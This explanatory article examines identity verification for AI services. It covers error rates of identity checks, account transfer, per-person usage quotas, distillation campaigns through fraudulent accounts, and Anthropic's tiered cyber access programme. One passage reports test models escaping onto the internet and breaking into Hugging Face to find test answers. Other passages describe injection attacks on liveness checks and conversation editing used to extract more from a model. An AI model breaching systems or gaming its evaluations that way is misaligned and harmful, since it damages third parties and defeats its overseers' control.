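| Document check | 10% | 10% | 13.8%, 0.6% |
| Liveness check | Under 7% | None given | 1.7%, under 0.5% |
| Face match | 0.01% | 1% | Under 0.01%, under 0.08% |

The weakness of document checks matters because an impostor doesn't have to beat every step. Someone with their own photo on a forged licence will pass the liveness check and the face match, so only the document check and the database lookup can stop them. A high face-matching score is therefore weak evidence that the whole check resists forgery.

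An honest user, on the other hand, has to pass every step. Suppose a system wrongly rejects 10% of genuine documents and 1% of genuine face matches, which are NIST's limits, and 5% of live people, which was the DHS minimum standard. If the errors are independent, the share of honest users who fail somewhere is

1 − (0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 15.4%

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested complete identity checks by having 3,991 people across the United States try five commercial products on their own phones. Four of the products rejected between 10.5% and 15.8% of these genuine users, and the fifth rejected 53.1%. The study counted only people who completed all five checks, so it may have left out some who had the most trouble.

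Participants in the study didn't learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to retake a bad photo. Claude users get more than one attempt. If 10% of honest users failed each attempt and attempts were independent, only 1% would fail twice. But someone with a worn licence and an old phone is likely to fail again for the same reason, so the real failure rate after retries should be between 1% and 10%. An operator could easily measure this rate, which would be more useful to prospective users than any of the component rates.

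### Who gets rejected

The errors affect some groups more than others. One of the five products Fatima and colleagues tested rejected 15.8% of users overall, but its rates for Black users and for people with the darkest skin tones were each above 21.3%. Another product rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander users less often than others. Two products showed no statistically clear difference between groups, which suggests that such gaps are avoidable. But the group with the darkest skin had only 576 people, so the study could have missed smaller gaps.

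NIST allows a biometric system to perform at most 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population. A system that wrongly rejects 0.6% of people overall may wrongly reject no more than 0.75% of any group. If the same rule applied to complete checks, the product that rejected 15.8% of users overall would fail, because it rejected more than the 19.75% of Black users the rule would allow.

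Lighting and phones also affect liveness checks. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive liveness systems on 634 volunteers. In office light with staff helping, seven systems kept false rejections below 3% on all three phones. Four did so when volunteers had only on-screen instructions, and only one did in near-darkness. Their statistical model predicts that a typical system's false rejection rate would rise from 1.4% in office light to 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in low light.

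The averages hide some strange results. In low light, one system rejected 66% of people using an iPhone 14 but only 4% of people using a Samsung Galaxy S22. Anthropic's advice to retake a failed photo in better light is therefore sound, but some users may need a different phone and would have no way to know this from the screen.

### What generated images have changed

The standard attack on a liveness check is to show the camera a printed photo, a screen or a mask. Generative AI has made it much easier to produce a convincing fake face or document. An attacker may not even need to show the fake to a camera, because in an injection attack, software feeds prepared images into the check as though the phone's camera had just taken them. The DHS liveness results measure how well systems resist fakes shown to a camera, so they may overstate the protection against injected ones.

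According to NIST, every kind of remote check is vulnerable to some form of injection attack, including a live video call with a trained agent. Liveness tests make these attacks harder but don't cover every case. NIST also requires checkers to look for signs that an image didn't come from a real camera and to analyse it for manipulation. A European standard for identity checks goes further by requiring independent testing against injection attacks.

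Researchers are looking for signals that are harder to fake than a face. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) uses phone sensor data recorded while the user takes the selfie, so an attacker with a fake video would also need matching sensor readings. The method is a promising supplement but not yet proven, because the experiments used simplified stand-ins for attacks and don't amount to a full evaluation under the European test method. Checking users in person avoids most of the problem, but an operator is unlikely to send chatbot subscribers to an office.

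### What a check costs

Anthropic's help page doesn't give a price for Persona's service, so this example assumes $1 per person. Checking all 10 million accounts in the earlier example would cost $10 million, or $1,000 for each of the 10,000 abusive accounts. Checking only the 107,900 flagged accounts would cost $107,900, or about $13 for each of the 8,000 abusive accounts among them. Whatever the price per check, checking everyone would cost about 74 times as much per abusive account.

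These sums leave out the staff who review failures and answer complaints. If one in ten honest people failed the universal check on the first attempt, about a million people would need another try or some help. Handling these cases might well cost a large operator more than the automated checks.

### Why a verified account can end up with someone else

An identity check establishes only who completed it at the time. Afterwards, a thief might steal the account's password, or a programmer might accidentally publish its API key. The verified person might also lend or sell the account, or pass the login on to a successor when leaving a job. Most remedies work much better against theft than against lending, where the verified person cooperates.

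#### Hardware passkeys

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays with the user, and the service holds a matching public key. At login, the service sends a fresh challenge, and the user's device signs it with the private key. A fake login page can't collect a reusable secret, because the user never types one.

Many passkeys can sync between a person's devices, which is convenient but lets the private key leave the device. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* bars synced passkeys at the highest of its three login levels, which requires a private key that cannot be exported. A hardware passkey meets this requirement by keeping the private key inside a physical device, such as a small USB key.

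OpenAI told individual members of its cybersecurity programme to turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security from 1 June 2026, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*. Organisations could instead attest that their own company login resists phishing. The setting accepts software passkeys as well as hardware-backed ones, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*. From 1 September, OpenAI required a hardware-backed passkey, according to FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*. Members who don't comply keep ChatGPT but lose their extra access.

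The Next Web's *OpenAI now lets you lock your ChatGPT account with a hardware key* notes that the setting also turns off recovery by email and text message, and puts the price of a pair of hardware keys at $68. A thief who takes over the user's email therefore can't use it to reset the account. Users get recovery keys to store somewhere safe. OpenAI warns that its support staff can't reset the password or add a new way to sign in, so someone who loses all their passkeys and recovery keys may be locked out.

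Hardware passkeys do little to stop users who willingly lend their accounts. Two colleagues in the same office can easily share a USB key. Sharing one with a stranger abroad, or with fifty people at once, is harder, especially when users must log in often. At its highest assurance level, NIST requires users to log in again at least every 12 hours and recommends ending a session after 15 idle minutes.

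#### Short-lived API keys

Passkeys are for people logging in. Software usually sends an API key instead, and anyone who copies that key can use it. A stolen key with no expiry date works until somebody notices the theft and revokes it. An expiry date limits how long a stolen key works. If a key lasts seven days and leaks at a random moment in that period, a thief can use it for three and a half days on average and seven at most.

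Anthropic applies a seven-day limit to the lowest tier of its cybersecurity programme. From 15 December 2026, that tier will no longer allow static or long-lived API keys and will require a login method that resists phishing. Anthropic recommends that customers switch to workload identity federation, in which a program proves its identity to a system the customer already trusts and receives a temporary pass, so it has no permanent key to leak. In Anthropic's developer console, the two higher tiers already require API keys to be turned off.

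An intruder who still controls the customer's server can obtain each new pass as it arrives, so expiry helps mainly when the secret has leaked but the system is secure. Expiry also doesn't identify which employee made a request.

#### Named seats

Named seats address that last problem by limiting access to particular people. Anthropic's middle tier allows up to 75 approved users per organisation and its highest tier up to 25, and only members of the team named in the application can have a seat. Administrators count towards the limit. If a customer exceeds the limit in the developer console, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

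At the bank with 20,000 staff and a dozen security testers, the testers can therefore have the access they need while everyone else keeps ordinary Claude. Smaller customers on Anthropic's Team plan can't separate users this way, so approval covers the whole team. This is less risky because they are limited to the lowest tier.

The operator still depends on the employer to know who uses each account. For its higher tiers, Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they use company-domain accounts and company-controlled devices and have run background checks. An attestation doesn't prove these claims, but it gives the operator grounds to end the arrangement if they turn out to be false.

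#### Repeat checks

In a repeat check, the operator or its vendor asks the current user for a new selfie and compares it with the one from the original verification. Of these remedies, only a repeat check tests whether the same person is still using the account. The operator or vendor must keep the original image or a template made from it, which adds to the privacy risk.

If the operator asks for a new selfie on the same date every year, someone who has lent out an account can come back to take it. An unannounced request with a short deadline is harder to plan for, though honest people who are on a plane or asleep will also miss it. NIST leaves the schedule to the checker but requires a written policy on what triggers a new check, and it gives account recovery and abandoned accounts as examples. These are sensible times to check because control of an account often changes then.

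### Noticing that an account has changed hands

An operator can rarely see a handover directly, so it has to look for changes in how the account is used. Suppose Maria, a verified security researcher, logs in from Lisbon on the same laptop most weekdays and asks about mobile apps. Then someone logs in to her account from a new device at a data centre in another country, replaces all the sign-in methods, and starts sending requests about industrial control systems around the clock.

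Each of these changes could be innocent. Maria might have a new laptop, a VPN that routes her traffic abroad, a new client, or a program that runs overnight. Together they are much more suspicious, but even a combination of them can flag mostly legitimate accounts. Suppose 100 of 100,000 verified accounts have changed hands, and a new device in a new country shows up in half of those 100 and in 2% of the rest. This signal would flag 50 transferred accounts and 1,998 others, so only 2.4% of the flagged accounts would have changed hands.

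Suppose the operator also checks whether the user replaced every sign-in method in the same week, which happens on 40% of transferred accounts and 0.5% of honest ones. If the two signals are independent, both appear on 20 transferred accounts and about 10 honest ones, so 67% of the accounts showing both have changed hands. In practice the signals overlap, because an honest user who loses a phone on holiday will log in from a new device abroad and then replace all their passkeys. The true share would therefore be lower, but still far higher than with one signal.

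The operator could then ask Maria to log in with the hardware key she registered before the change. If she no longer has it, a new selfie can usually confirm that it is her. NIST treats an unexpected location or network address as a reason for extra checks, not as a substitute for a login factor. It also tells services to assess whether such signals harm legitimate users. Until Maria passes a check, the operator can remove the special access and leave the ordinary chatbot working, which disrupts an honest traveller much less than a suspension would.

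The sale of an account is harder to detect than a theft, because a victim of theft will probably complain, while a seller hands over the login willingly and may even take the verification selfie for the buyer. A company can also change owners while keeping the same domain, administrator accounts and registration number. An operator could recheck the company's registry entry periodically, but this won't reveal the change if the registry doesn't record owners.

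## Setting usage limits per person instead of per account

Operators limit how much each account may request from a model in a given time. A limit like this, called a quota, works well against someone with one account. It works badly against someone who can open as many accounts as they like, because

total use = number of accounts × quota per account

Suppose each account gets 1,000 exchanges a month, where an exchange is one request and the model's answer. Someone with 10 accounts gets 10,000 exchanges, and someone with 1,000 accounts gets a million. If opening an account takes only an email address, the operator can't limit how many accounts one person opens. When the operator halves the quota, an abuser can make up for it by doubling their number of accounts, which takes little effort, while an honest user with one account loses half their allowance.

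Identity verification lets the operator give each person one quota to share among all their accounts, so opening a second account doesn't provide any extra usage. To get more, an abuser has to forge or steal an ID, or find someone else willing to show theirs. The operator can also set one quota for each registered company, but then has to watch for people who register several companies.

The operator also has to notice when the same person verifies twice. It or its vendor would have to compare names and dates of birth, or faces, as well as document numbers, because one person's passport and driver's licence have different numbers.

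### One ID, one organisation

OpenAI has a rule of this kind for organisations that use its API. The original version let each ID verify one organisation every 90 days, which slowed repeat verifications without capping the total. Someone who verified an organisation on 1 January could verify another on 1 April and a fifth before the end of December. A group with 100 IDs could verify 100 organisations immediately and 500 within the year. Someone whose organisation OpenAI had banned would have to wait at most 90 days to verify another with the same ID.

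Under the current rule of one account or organisation per person, the group can use the same 100 IDs to verify only 100 organisations, no matter how long it waits. OpenAI warns that anyone who attempts several verifications may lose access.

The stricter rule is also harder on honest people. When OpenAI launched the check, a developer complained in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's forum, that the 90-day limit didn't account for how many organisations a person runs. Read literally, the new rule also stops an employee who has verified her firm's organisation from later verifying her own account or her next employer's. A firm can avoid some of these problems by choosing carefully whose ID it uses.

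OpenAI limits how many organisations a person can verify, and a separate quota limits how much each organisation can use. Together, these limit each person's use of models that only verified organisations can reach, but people can still open more accounts to get more use of all other models.

### What the usage tiers depend on

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sort API customers into usage tiers, and higher tiers have higher quotas. In late 2025, OpenAI's tiers required $5 to $1,000 of spending (Willison, 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*), and Anthropic's required credit purchases of $5 to $400. The three companies' rules have since diverged.

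| Operator | Tiers | What moves a customer up | Monthly spending cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Free, Build, Launch, Grow | Total credit purchases of $5, $100 and $500 | $100, $500, $5,000 and $200,000 |
| Anthropic | Evaluation, Start, Build, Scale | Usage history and account standing | $500, $1,000 and $200,000 from Start upwards |
| Google | Free, Tier 1, Tier 2, Tier 3 | A billing account, then $100 paid and 3 days, then $1,000 paid and 30 days | $250, $2,000 and $20,000 to over $100,000 from Tier 1 upwards |

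None of the three lists identity verification as a way to reach a higher tier. OpenAI uses verification to decide which models a customer can access, and its *Rate limits* explains that reaching a higher tier doesn't by itself give access to a model. OpenAI also applies its limits to organisations and projects, not to individual users.

A spending requirement is a weak barrier to someone who wants a lot of answers. A customer who buys $500 of credit to enter OpenAI's top tier can spend all of it on the model, so the requirement adds no extra cost. A thief can also get past it by paying with someone else's card.

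Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* now says that no deposit or purchase moves a customer to higher limits. New organisations may start in the Evaluation tier, which has lower limits than the standard ones. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes this as a measure against fraud and abuse. An abuser can buy credit in a minute but needs time to build a record of normal use.

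Google requires both money and time before it moves a customer to a higher tier. It counts the days from the customer's first successful payment, so an abuser has to keep an account alive for a month to reach the top tier. Someone who wants to spend $20,000 at once would need 80 billing accounts in Tier 1, or 10 in Tier 2 after waiting three days. Google sets request limits per project but applies the spending cap to the billing account, so opening more projects under one billing account doesn't raise the cap. The cap works like a limit per person, but a billing account is only a little harder to duplicate than a project and much easier to duplicate than a passport.

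### The distillation campaigns

The largest known cases of users spreading their requests over many accounts involve distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A competitor that does it secretly needs a huge number of answers, and each request can look harmless. One typical prompt was a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. Variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, and this pattern was the sign of distillation.

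In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of making over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax.

The companies wanted different things from Claude. DeepSeek had it write out the reasoning behind finished answers and grade answers to guide another model's training. Moonshot concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). MiniMax also wanted coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

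Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that controlled large numbers of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The February totals come to about 670 exchanges per account. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said the campaigns lasted from weeks to months, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Over two months, 670 exchanges is about 11 a day, which is ordinary for someone who writes software with Claude. A cap of 1,000 a month would not have affected the average account, but it would have stopped some of the busier ones. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 each.

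OpenAI had made its own accusations on 12 February, in a memo to a US House committee. According to Reuters (Seetharaman and Arámburo), OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers, which pass on requests and can hide who sent them. Taipei Times (2026) reported that DeepSeek employees had also written code to collect answers automatically, and that OpenAI's attempts to block distillation hadn't ended the problem. According to Just Security, Google's threat researchers documented similar attempts against Gemini.

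Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported much larger campaigns. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, over 12.1 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million in 17 days to Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), and over 400,000 in 20 days to the phone maker Xiaomi. The total is about 190 million, roughly 12 times the February total, though some of the increase may reflect better detection.

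Anthropic gave the number of accounts for some of these campaigns, so it's possible to work out how busy the average account was.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | Weeks to months | About 670 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
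| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 270 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 56 |

At that pace, a cap of 1,000 exchanges a month would have stopped Alibaba's accounts on their second day. But Alibaba could have spread the work over more accounts. When Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

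The Moonshot accounts would have been almost impossible to catch with a cap, since they averaged fewer than six requests a day. According to Anthropic, Moonshot was secretly forwarding requests from customers of its own chatbot, Kimi, to Claude, showing them Claude's answers, and saving at least some of the exchanges for training. The requests came from real people with unrelated tasks, so they would also have looked much more normal than thousands of versions of one prompt.

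SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought some of its training data from vendors who had recorded other people's exchanges with Claude. A per-person limit can't stop a company from buying answers that ordinary users have already received.

All of these counts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter and whose logs outsiders can't check. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't replied to Fox News when it reported the February accusations. The NSA, CISA and FBI have made similar accusations against six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Their accusations make the general pattern more credible but don't confirm the number of accounts.

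### Adding up the use of linked accounts

An operator that can't tell which person is behind each account can still look for accounts that seem to have the same owner and add up their use. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and request metadata, the technical details attached to each request, and traced some of the accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. Once the accounts are linked, the operator can see that one customer made 150,000 exchanges, even if each account made only a few hundred.

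Distillers try to remove these links. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise. Alibaba's first pool used throwaway email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. The links can also mislead, because students at one university may share an internet address, and students on one course may send nearly identical requests.

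Verification would let the operator link accounts without relying on the user's habits, but only if a distiller reused identities. If 24,000 different people had each lent an ID, the operator would see 24,000 people in its records and would still need the payment and timing data to discover that they were working together. Verification would mainly have made each account more expensive to obtain and replace.

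### What a limit per person would cost a distiller

Suppose an operator limits each account to 1,000 exchanges a month, and a distiller wants 16 million in one month. The distiller needs 16,000 accounts. At an invented price of $1 each, they cost $16,000, or a tenth of a cent per exchange. If the operator instead applies the limit to each verified person, the distiller needs 16,000 identities. At an invented price of $30 to borrow each one, they cost $480,000, or 3 cents per exchange. In both cases, the distiller must also pay for the model itself or steal access to it.

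A large AI company would probably still pay the $480,000, which is about 9% of DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million, a figure the US agencies consider misleadingly low. A company willing to wait would pay less, because each identity gets a new quota every month. Over four months, the distiller would need only 4,000 identities, for $120,000.

A distillation campaign of Alibaba's size, with 151 million exchanges in three months, would need about 50,000 identities, costing $1.5 million. Alibaba could afford that, but recruiting 50,000 people without anyone reporting it might be a bigger obstacle than the money.

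Buyers who earn little from each answer would drop out first. Suppose a spammer earns $1 per 1,000 messages, uses one exchange for each message, and gets 1,000 exchanges from each account or identity. Before paying for the model, the spammer breaks even at $1 per account and loses $29 per 1,000 messages at $30 per identity. A student who wants to train a small model as a hobby might give up too. But the limit wouldn't affect someone who needs only a few harmful answers, such as a scammer writing one convincing letter.

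Linking accounts and banning them early makes distilling through borrowed identities much more expensive. If the operator bans each identity after 250 exchanges, the distiller needs 64,000 of them, which cost $1.92 million. The operator must also recognise a banned person who tries to verify again, or the distiller can reuse the same people.

The operator also has to limit unverified use, or the distiller will avoid verification. Suppose verified people get 1,000 exchanges a month and unverified accounts get 100. If an unverified account costs $1, each exchange costs 1 cent, a third of the price with a borrowed identity. To make the two equally expensive, the operator would have to cut the unverified quota to about 33 exchanges a month, or roughly one a day. Many people who now use a chatbot without showing an ID would find that too little.

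Even a limit of 1,000 a month would be too low for many programmers, because a coding agent can send dozens of requests for one task. Businesses need far more: an organisation in Anthropic's Scale tier may spend $200,000 a month, which would pay for all 16 million exchanges if they cost 1.25 cents each. An operator that sets strict limits for individuals therefore has to check companies carefully before raising theirs. According to Anthropic, MiniMax has already set up a shell company, with no obvious connection to MiniMax, to resell access to American models and collect the exchanges.

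### What the operators have done instead

Neither Anthropic nor the US agencies have relied mainly on per-person limits. In February, Anthropic said it had built classifiers (programs that judge requests) to detect distillation and coordinated accounts, and had shared technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers most often set up fraudulent accounts through these programmes.

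By September, Anthropic was trying to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one at a time. It can also require ID from accounts that seem to be reselling Claude or operating from an unsupported country, and it bans those that fail, but it has to notice an account before it can ask for ID.

Other measures make the answers less useful for training. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Since Claude Fable 5.1, new API accounts also can't edit earlier parts of a conversation, which was a common way to trick the model into revealing more. These measures work however many accounts a distiller has, but the distiller can switch to another model. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable because of its safeguards, then switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model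 that it considered less well protected.

The US agencies advise companies to look for new accounts that use their full allowance immediately and subscriptions with unusually heavy use. Chinese companies had bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which is the reverse of one person holding many accounts. The agencies also recommend that companies link activity across companies and subtly change the answers they give suspected distillers. Changing answers is risky because an honest customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. Identity checks aren't among the agencies' three immediate recommendations.

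Users have so far found ways around tighter controls. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that a House committee found Chinese users had kept their access through resellers and foreign intermediaries after US companies strengthened their controls. Klein told Fox News that there was no immediate "silver bullet".

### Are the companies protecting their lead?

Some critics think the American companies are using accusations of fraud to hold back competitors. Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that companies throughout the industry use distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times).

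Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to doing it secretly, without permission and through fraudulent accounts. Its main argument is that a model trained on Claude's answers can gain Claude's abilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can use those abilities if the developer publishes the model. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distilled models became more capable in dangerous areas of biology and hacking even when the answers they were trained on contained little about either subject.

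The critics have a point about motive, since Anthropic writes that it supports export controls to help maintain America's lead in AI and that distillation undermines those controls. But a commercial motive doesn't make stolen cards and false identities acceptable, and Moonshot's customers had reason to object if their private data was going to another company without their knowledge. The safety argument is also plausible, though it would be stronger if independent researchers had repeated Anthropic's experiments.

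A limit per person would also give the operator more power over people who aren't competitors. An academic who wanted to ask Claude 50,000 questions to test it for bias would reach a cap of 1,000 a month as quickly as a distiller would. The distiller could get around the cap by borrowing another 49 identities, but an honest academic would have to ask the company for permission to study its product.

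## Opening restricted capabilities to verified users

Operators limit what a model will do for ordinary accounts, especially in cybersecurity, but some now lift part of this restriction for people who prove who they are and what they do. In a case described by AppSec Santa (2026), Claude's safeguards blocked a security researcher's work in the morning, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had approved the researcher by the afternoon. Anthropic had learned who the researcher was, while the researcher's skills and intentions had stayed the same.

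### What the text of a request leaves out

A classifier can assess only the text of a request, and a defender and an attacker can send the same text, as in Cato's example of the hospital network. The operator can use a passport and a job on a security team to establish who is asking and why, but not whether the target's owner has agreed to the test. The operator also needs some proof of the owner's authorisation, because even a qualified tester who breaks in without it is an intruder.

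A hypothetical example illustrates how much this evidence could help. Suppose 100,000 people ask for a program that exploits a known flaw, of whom 1,000 are attackers and the rest are defenders. Ninety percent of the defenders can prove their job, and 5% of the attackers can forge or buy such proof. Among those who pass this check, 80% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers can also produce written permission for a test.

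| Evidence the operator requires | Defenders served | Attackers served | Attackers as a share of those served |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Proof of a security job | 89,100 | 50 | about 1 in 1,800 |
| Proof of a job and written permission | 71,280 | 5 | about 1 in 14,300 |

The two checks stop 995 of the 1,000 attackers but also turn away 27,720 honest people. In practice, the second check would probably stop fewer attackers than this, since someone who can forge an employment record can usually forge a letter too.

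### The case for differential access

Differential access means deliberately giving defenders more access to a capability than attackers can get. Its advocates think that refusing dangerous requests from everyone would often backfire. Attackers can use open-weight models slightly behind the frontier or steal a stronger one, and a government can build its own. Defenders mostly follow the rules, so a blanket refusal can leave them with worse tools than their attackers.

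In summer 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with reduced refusals when the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. Hugging Face's responders couldn't use frontier models during the incident, as Alex Goller of the security company Illumio noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. The attacking models were therefore running with fewer restrictions than the frontier models offered to the responders.

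How tightly to restrict a capability depends partly on how dangerous it is. For a weak capability, the operator can give everyone access and focus on helping defenders adopt it. For a stronger one, it can vet applicants, and for the most dangerous, it can refuse by default and admit a handful of organisations. The operator also has to consider how many people depend on a defender and whether that defender can keep a powerful tool from being stolen. These considerations can conflict, since a town's water utility may be critical to every resident but have nobody on staff who could secure an account.

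One solution is to give such a defender the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly. Someone who can only receive a suggested patch or a security alert has much less opportunity for misuse. In Anthropic's scanning product, Claude Mythos, the company's most capable family of models for cybersecurity, reads the customer's code and returns a list of flaws with proposed fixes, but the customer can't ask it to write an attack.

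Any advantage for defenders is temporary. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to organisations that secure important software, starting with about 50 in April, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026).

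Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic found 5,500 more in open-source software by October. It is much less clear how many have been fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes after seven months. Anthropic's total for partners comes from a survey of some of them, and fewer than half of those surveyed shared how many flaws they had patched, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Dividing 217 by 129,000 would not give a reliable repair rate, because partners found many of those flaws in their own systems, where an outsider may never see the repair. Still, defenders gain little head start from finding flaws if they fix few of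 them, and differential access does not by itself speed up the fixing.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams looser safeguards on its less specialised models. The public versions of Claude block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), but anyone can use them to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. Members of the expanded programme get the same models in every tier, including Mythos, but higher tiers have looser safeguards.

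| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Main proof | Identity or business verification, a description of the work | The same, plus evidence of an established testing team or firm | The same, plus authority to test such systems and a reason the middle tier isn't enough |
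| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

#### Defense Access

Anthropic designed the lowest tier for people who protect systems. It is open to company security teams, universities, volunteers who maintain open-source software, and individual researchers. Critical infrastructure operators of any size can qualify, including regional hospitals and municipal utilities, according to Nex Panama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of the announcement.

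Applicants must pass the usual identity or business check, describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. Organisations must also attest that they use multi-factor authentication and short-lived API keys. This is a light check for a tier that allows malware analysis, but Anthropic's own test suggests that the safeguards still block most of what an attacker would want.

#### Red Team Access

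A red team attacks its own organisation, or a client, to find weaknesses before a real attacker does. Red teams need a model that will help with the attack itself, so Anthropic asks them for more information.

A company's in-house team must prove that the company has a serious security programme, for example with a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme that has run for at least 12 months. The company names the team and its leader, and confirms that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. It also submits evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. A government red team provides much the same information, but does not have to prove that it has a security programme.

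A well-known testing firm may need only one recognised credential in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE system, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A firm without such a credential has to meet the longer list of requirements for small firms, including the one-year registration and two certified testers. Meeting the requirements doesn't guarantee approval in either case.

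These credentials are better evidence of competence than of honesty, because someone who can find a new vulnerability and report it for credit can also find one and keep it secret. A public record does give the firm a reputation to lose, and the advance approval of each test addresses honesty more directly. But Anthropic accepts the organisation's own confirmation of that approval, so a dishonest applicant could lie about it.

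Red Team members must restrict outbound network traffic, in addition to the background checks and the rules on company accounts and devices. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, Claude still blocks actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems.

#### Specialized Access

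The highest tier covers tests of systems whose failure could endanger lives or disrupt markets, such as flight operating systems and the networks banks use to send each other money. An applicant must show that it is authorized to test such systems and list the tasks it can't complete with Red Team Access. Running a power station isn't enough to qualify. The applicant also needs single sign-on, which puts staff logins under central control, and managed devices with malware protection.

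Anthropic reviews each application together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier without a new review for the models they already used. Anthropic still prohibits some uses in this tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. These prohibitions apply even if a tester claims to have permission.

While an organisation waits for a decision on a higher tier, it can use a lower one if it qualifies. A large company can also give its red team one tier and its other security staff another.

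### Why members give up zero data retention

Some businesses have a zero data retention arrangement, in which the operator doesn't store their requests and answers. Anthropic normally requires members of its cyber programme to give this up. The classifier stops dangerous requests from ordinary accounts before the model helps, but it lets many such requests through from Red Team accounts. The operator therefore depends more on noticing misuse by those accounts afterwards.

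Misuse may be visible only across several requests. A red team might ask Claude on Monday to map a company's network, on Tuesday to write an exploit for one of its servers, and on Wednesday to copy a test database. This is normal work for a red team, but it's a crime if the company never hired them. An operator that keeps no records can't compare Monday's target with Wednesday's, or check a complaint from the company a month later.

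Human reviewers also need records. Amazon Bedrock, one of the cloud services that sell access to Claude, doesn't yet let people review automated safety warnings, so Anthropic limits the programme on Bedrock to customers already exempt from data retention. These customers can also use the programme with zero data retention elsewhere, but only for work on their own systems.

The stored records are themselves a risk, as Cato warned, and may contain working exploits for unpatched flaws. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. That would avoid collecting every customer's secrets in one place, but Anthropic would need a way to stop customers from deleting evidence of their own misuse.

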